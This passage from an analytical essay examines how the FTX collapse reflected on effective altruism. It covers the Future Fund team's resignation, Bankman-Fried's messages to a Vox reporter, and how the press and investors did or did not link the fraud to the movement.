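If effective altruism encouraged the fraud, something in its ideas or the way people taught them needs to change. If it only gave Bankman-Fried an excuse, he might have found another, and the movement's mistake was to trust him so easily. Moskovitz left out the possibility that Bankman-Fried's beliefs had nothing to do with the fraud. He criticised the movement but continued to support it, and Open Philanthropy still planned to fund longtermist work.

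### The Future Fund's resignation and the messages to Vox

The people who gave away Bankman-Fried's money also broke with him. The Future Fund's team resigned the day after Sequoia's letter. They cited possible "deception or dishonesty", according to Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Sequoia had reassured its investors that they would hardly notice the loss, but the Future Fund's team could offer its grantees little more than an apology. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they deeply regretted the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" that many grantees were in.

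MacAskill went further in *A personal statement on FTX*, writing that if people at FTX had deceived others and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He accepted that association with his ideas had won FTX some of its goodwill, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed" (Hoffower, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist*). Huang similarly defended cryptocurrency by arguing that Bankman-Fried had betrayed its values, while Moskovitz was less willing to clear effective altruism's ideas of blame.

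Late on 15 November, Bankman-Fried exchanged Twitter messages with Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter with ties to effective altruism, who published them the next day. When she asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, he replied "Yeah" and added that this wasn't all of it "but it's a lot". He called talking about ethics a "dumb game we woke Westerners play" to make people like them, according to Al-Sibai's *Sam Bankman-Fried Admits the "Ethics Stuff" Was "Mostly a Front"*.

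Many people on social media took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism. Others disagreed in the EA Forum discussion *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*. Piper had been asking about his earlier statements that there were strong moral limits on what a person may do for the greater good, so on their reading he admitted only to pretending to accept those limits. He might still have sincerely wanted to do as much good as possible and thought that this justified breaking ordinary moral rules.

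If Bankman-Fried had faked his altruism, effective altruists were among the people he fooled. But if he had faked only his respect for moral limits, he may have followed one version of their reasoning further than he admitted. His donations while at Jane Street make it unlikely that he faked all of it.

His words are also poor evidence of what he believed, because he was trying to explain away a disaster. In the same exchange he said he "didn't want to do sketchy stuff" and that each decision had seemed fine at the time. After Piper published the messages, he called some of his remarks "thoughtless or overly strong" and said he had been venting in private, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried says 'f\*ck regulators' in wide-ranging interview with Vox* (2022). Piper answered that she had emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about the conversation, and that he had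 replied.

### The press made a connection that investors did not

Even before these messages, journalists were linking FTX's failure to effective altruism. On the day of the bankruptcy, Axios called Bankman-Fried the movement's "standard-bearer" and wrote that his downfall had damaged it. Gizmodo quoted the journalist Teddy Schleifer, who had posted the Future Fund's resignation letter on Twitter and called it "a holy-shit moment in the world of effective altruism". On 14 November Fortune reported that some people blamed Bankman-Fried's effective altruism "mindset" for FTX's troubles. The next day Hoffower suggested that his altruism might have caused his downfall. Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* described the movement as "tainted".

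Some of these articles suggested how effective altruism could have led to the collapse. Axios argued that Bankman-Fried had "no real fear of losing money" because he had pledged to give everything away and claimed not to want luxuries. Hoffower thought his determination to make money for charity might have made him desperate to cover FTX's losses. Both explanations are plausible, but neither journalist had evidence that he reasoned this way when he took customers' deposits.

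The press relied on very few sources for the connection. Fortune, Hoffower and Blockworks quoted the same tweet by Moskovitz, who had raised two possibilities without offering evidence for either. Axios took its account of Bankman-Fried's philosophy from the profile that Sequoia had just deleted, and offered to send readers a copy. Sequoia's profile helped journalists make the connection, though its letter appears to have avoided it.

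Temasek and the Ontario pension plan published their statements on 17 November, days after these reports began circulating and a day after Bankman-Fried's messages to Piper became public. Either investor could have quoted the messages to claim that a fake altruist had charmed it, but neither did, and neither mentioned effective altruism. Bloomberg's report of Sequoia's call on 22 November does not mention it either. These omissions fit the evidence from 2021 that the investors had cared mainly about growth and regulation.

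Their silence is weaker evidence of what they privately thought. Temasek warned that investigations limited what it could discuss, and Lin later said that Sequoia had to keep quiet while prosecutors built their case. These investors were also defending their due diligence, which gave them a strong reason not to admit that a founder's promises to charity had impressed them.
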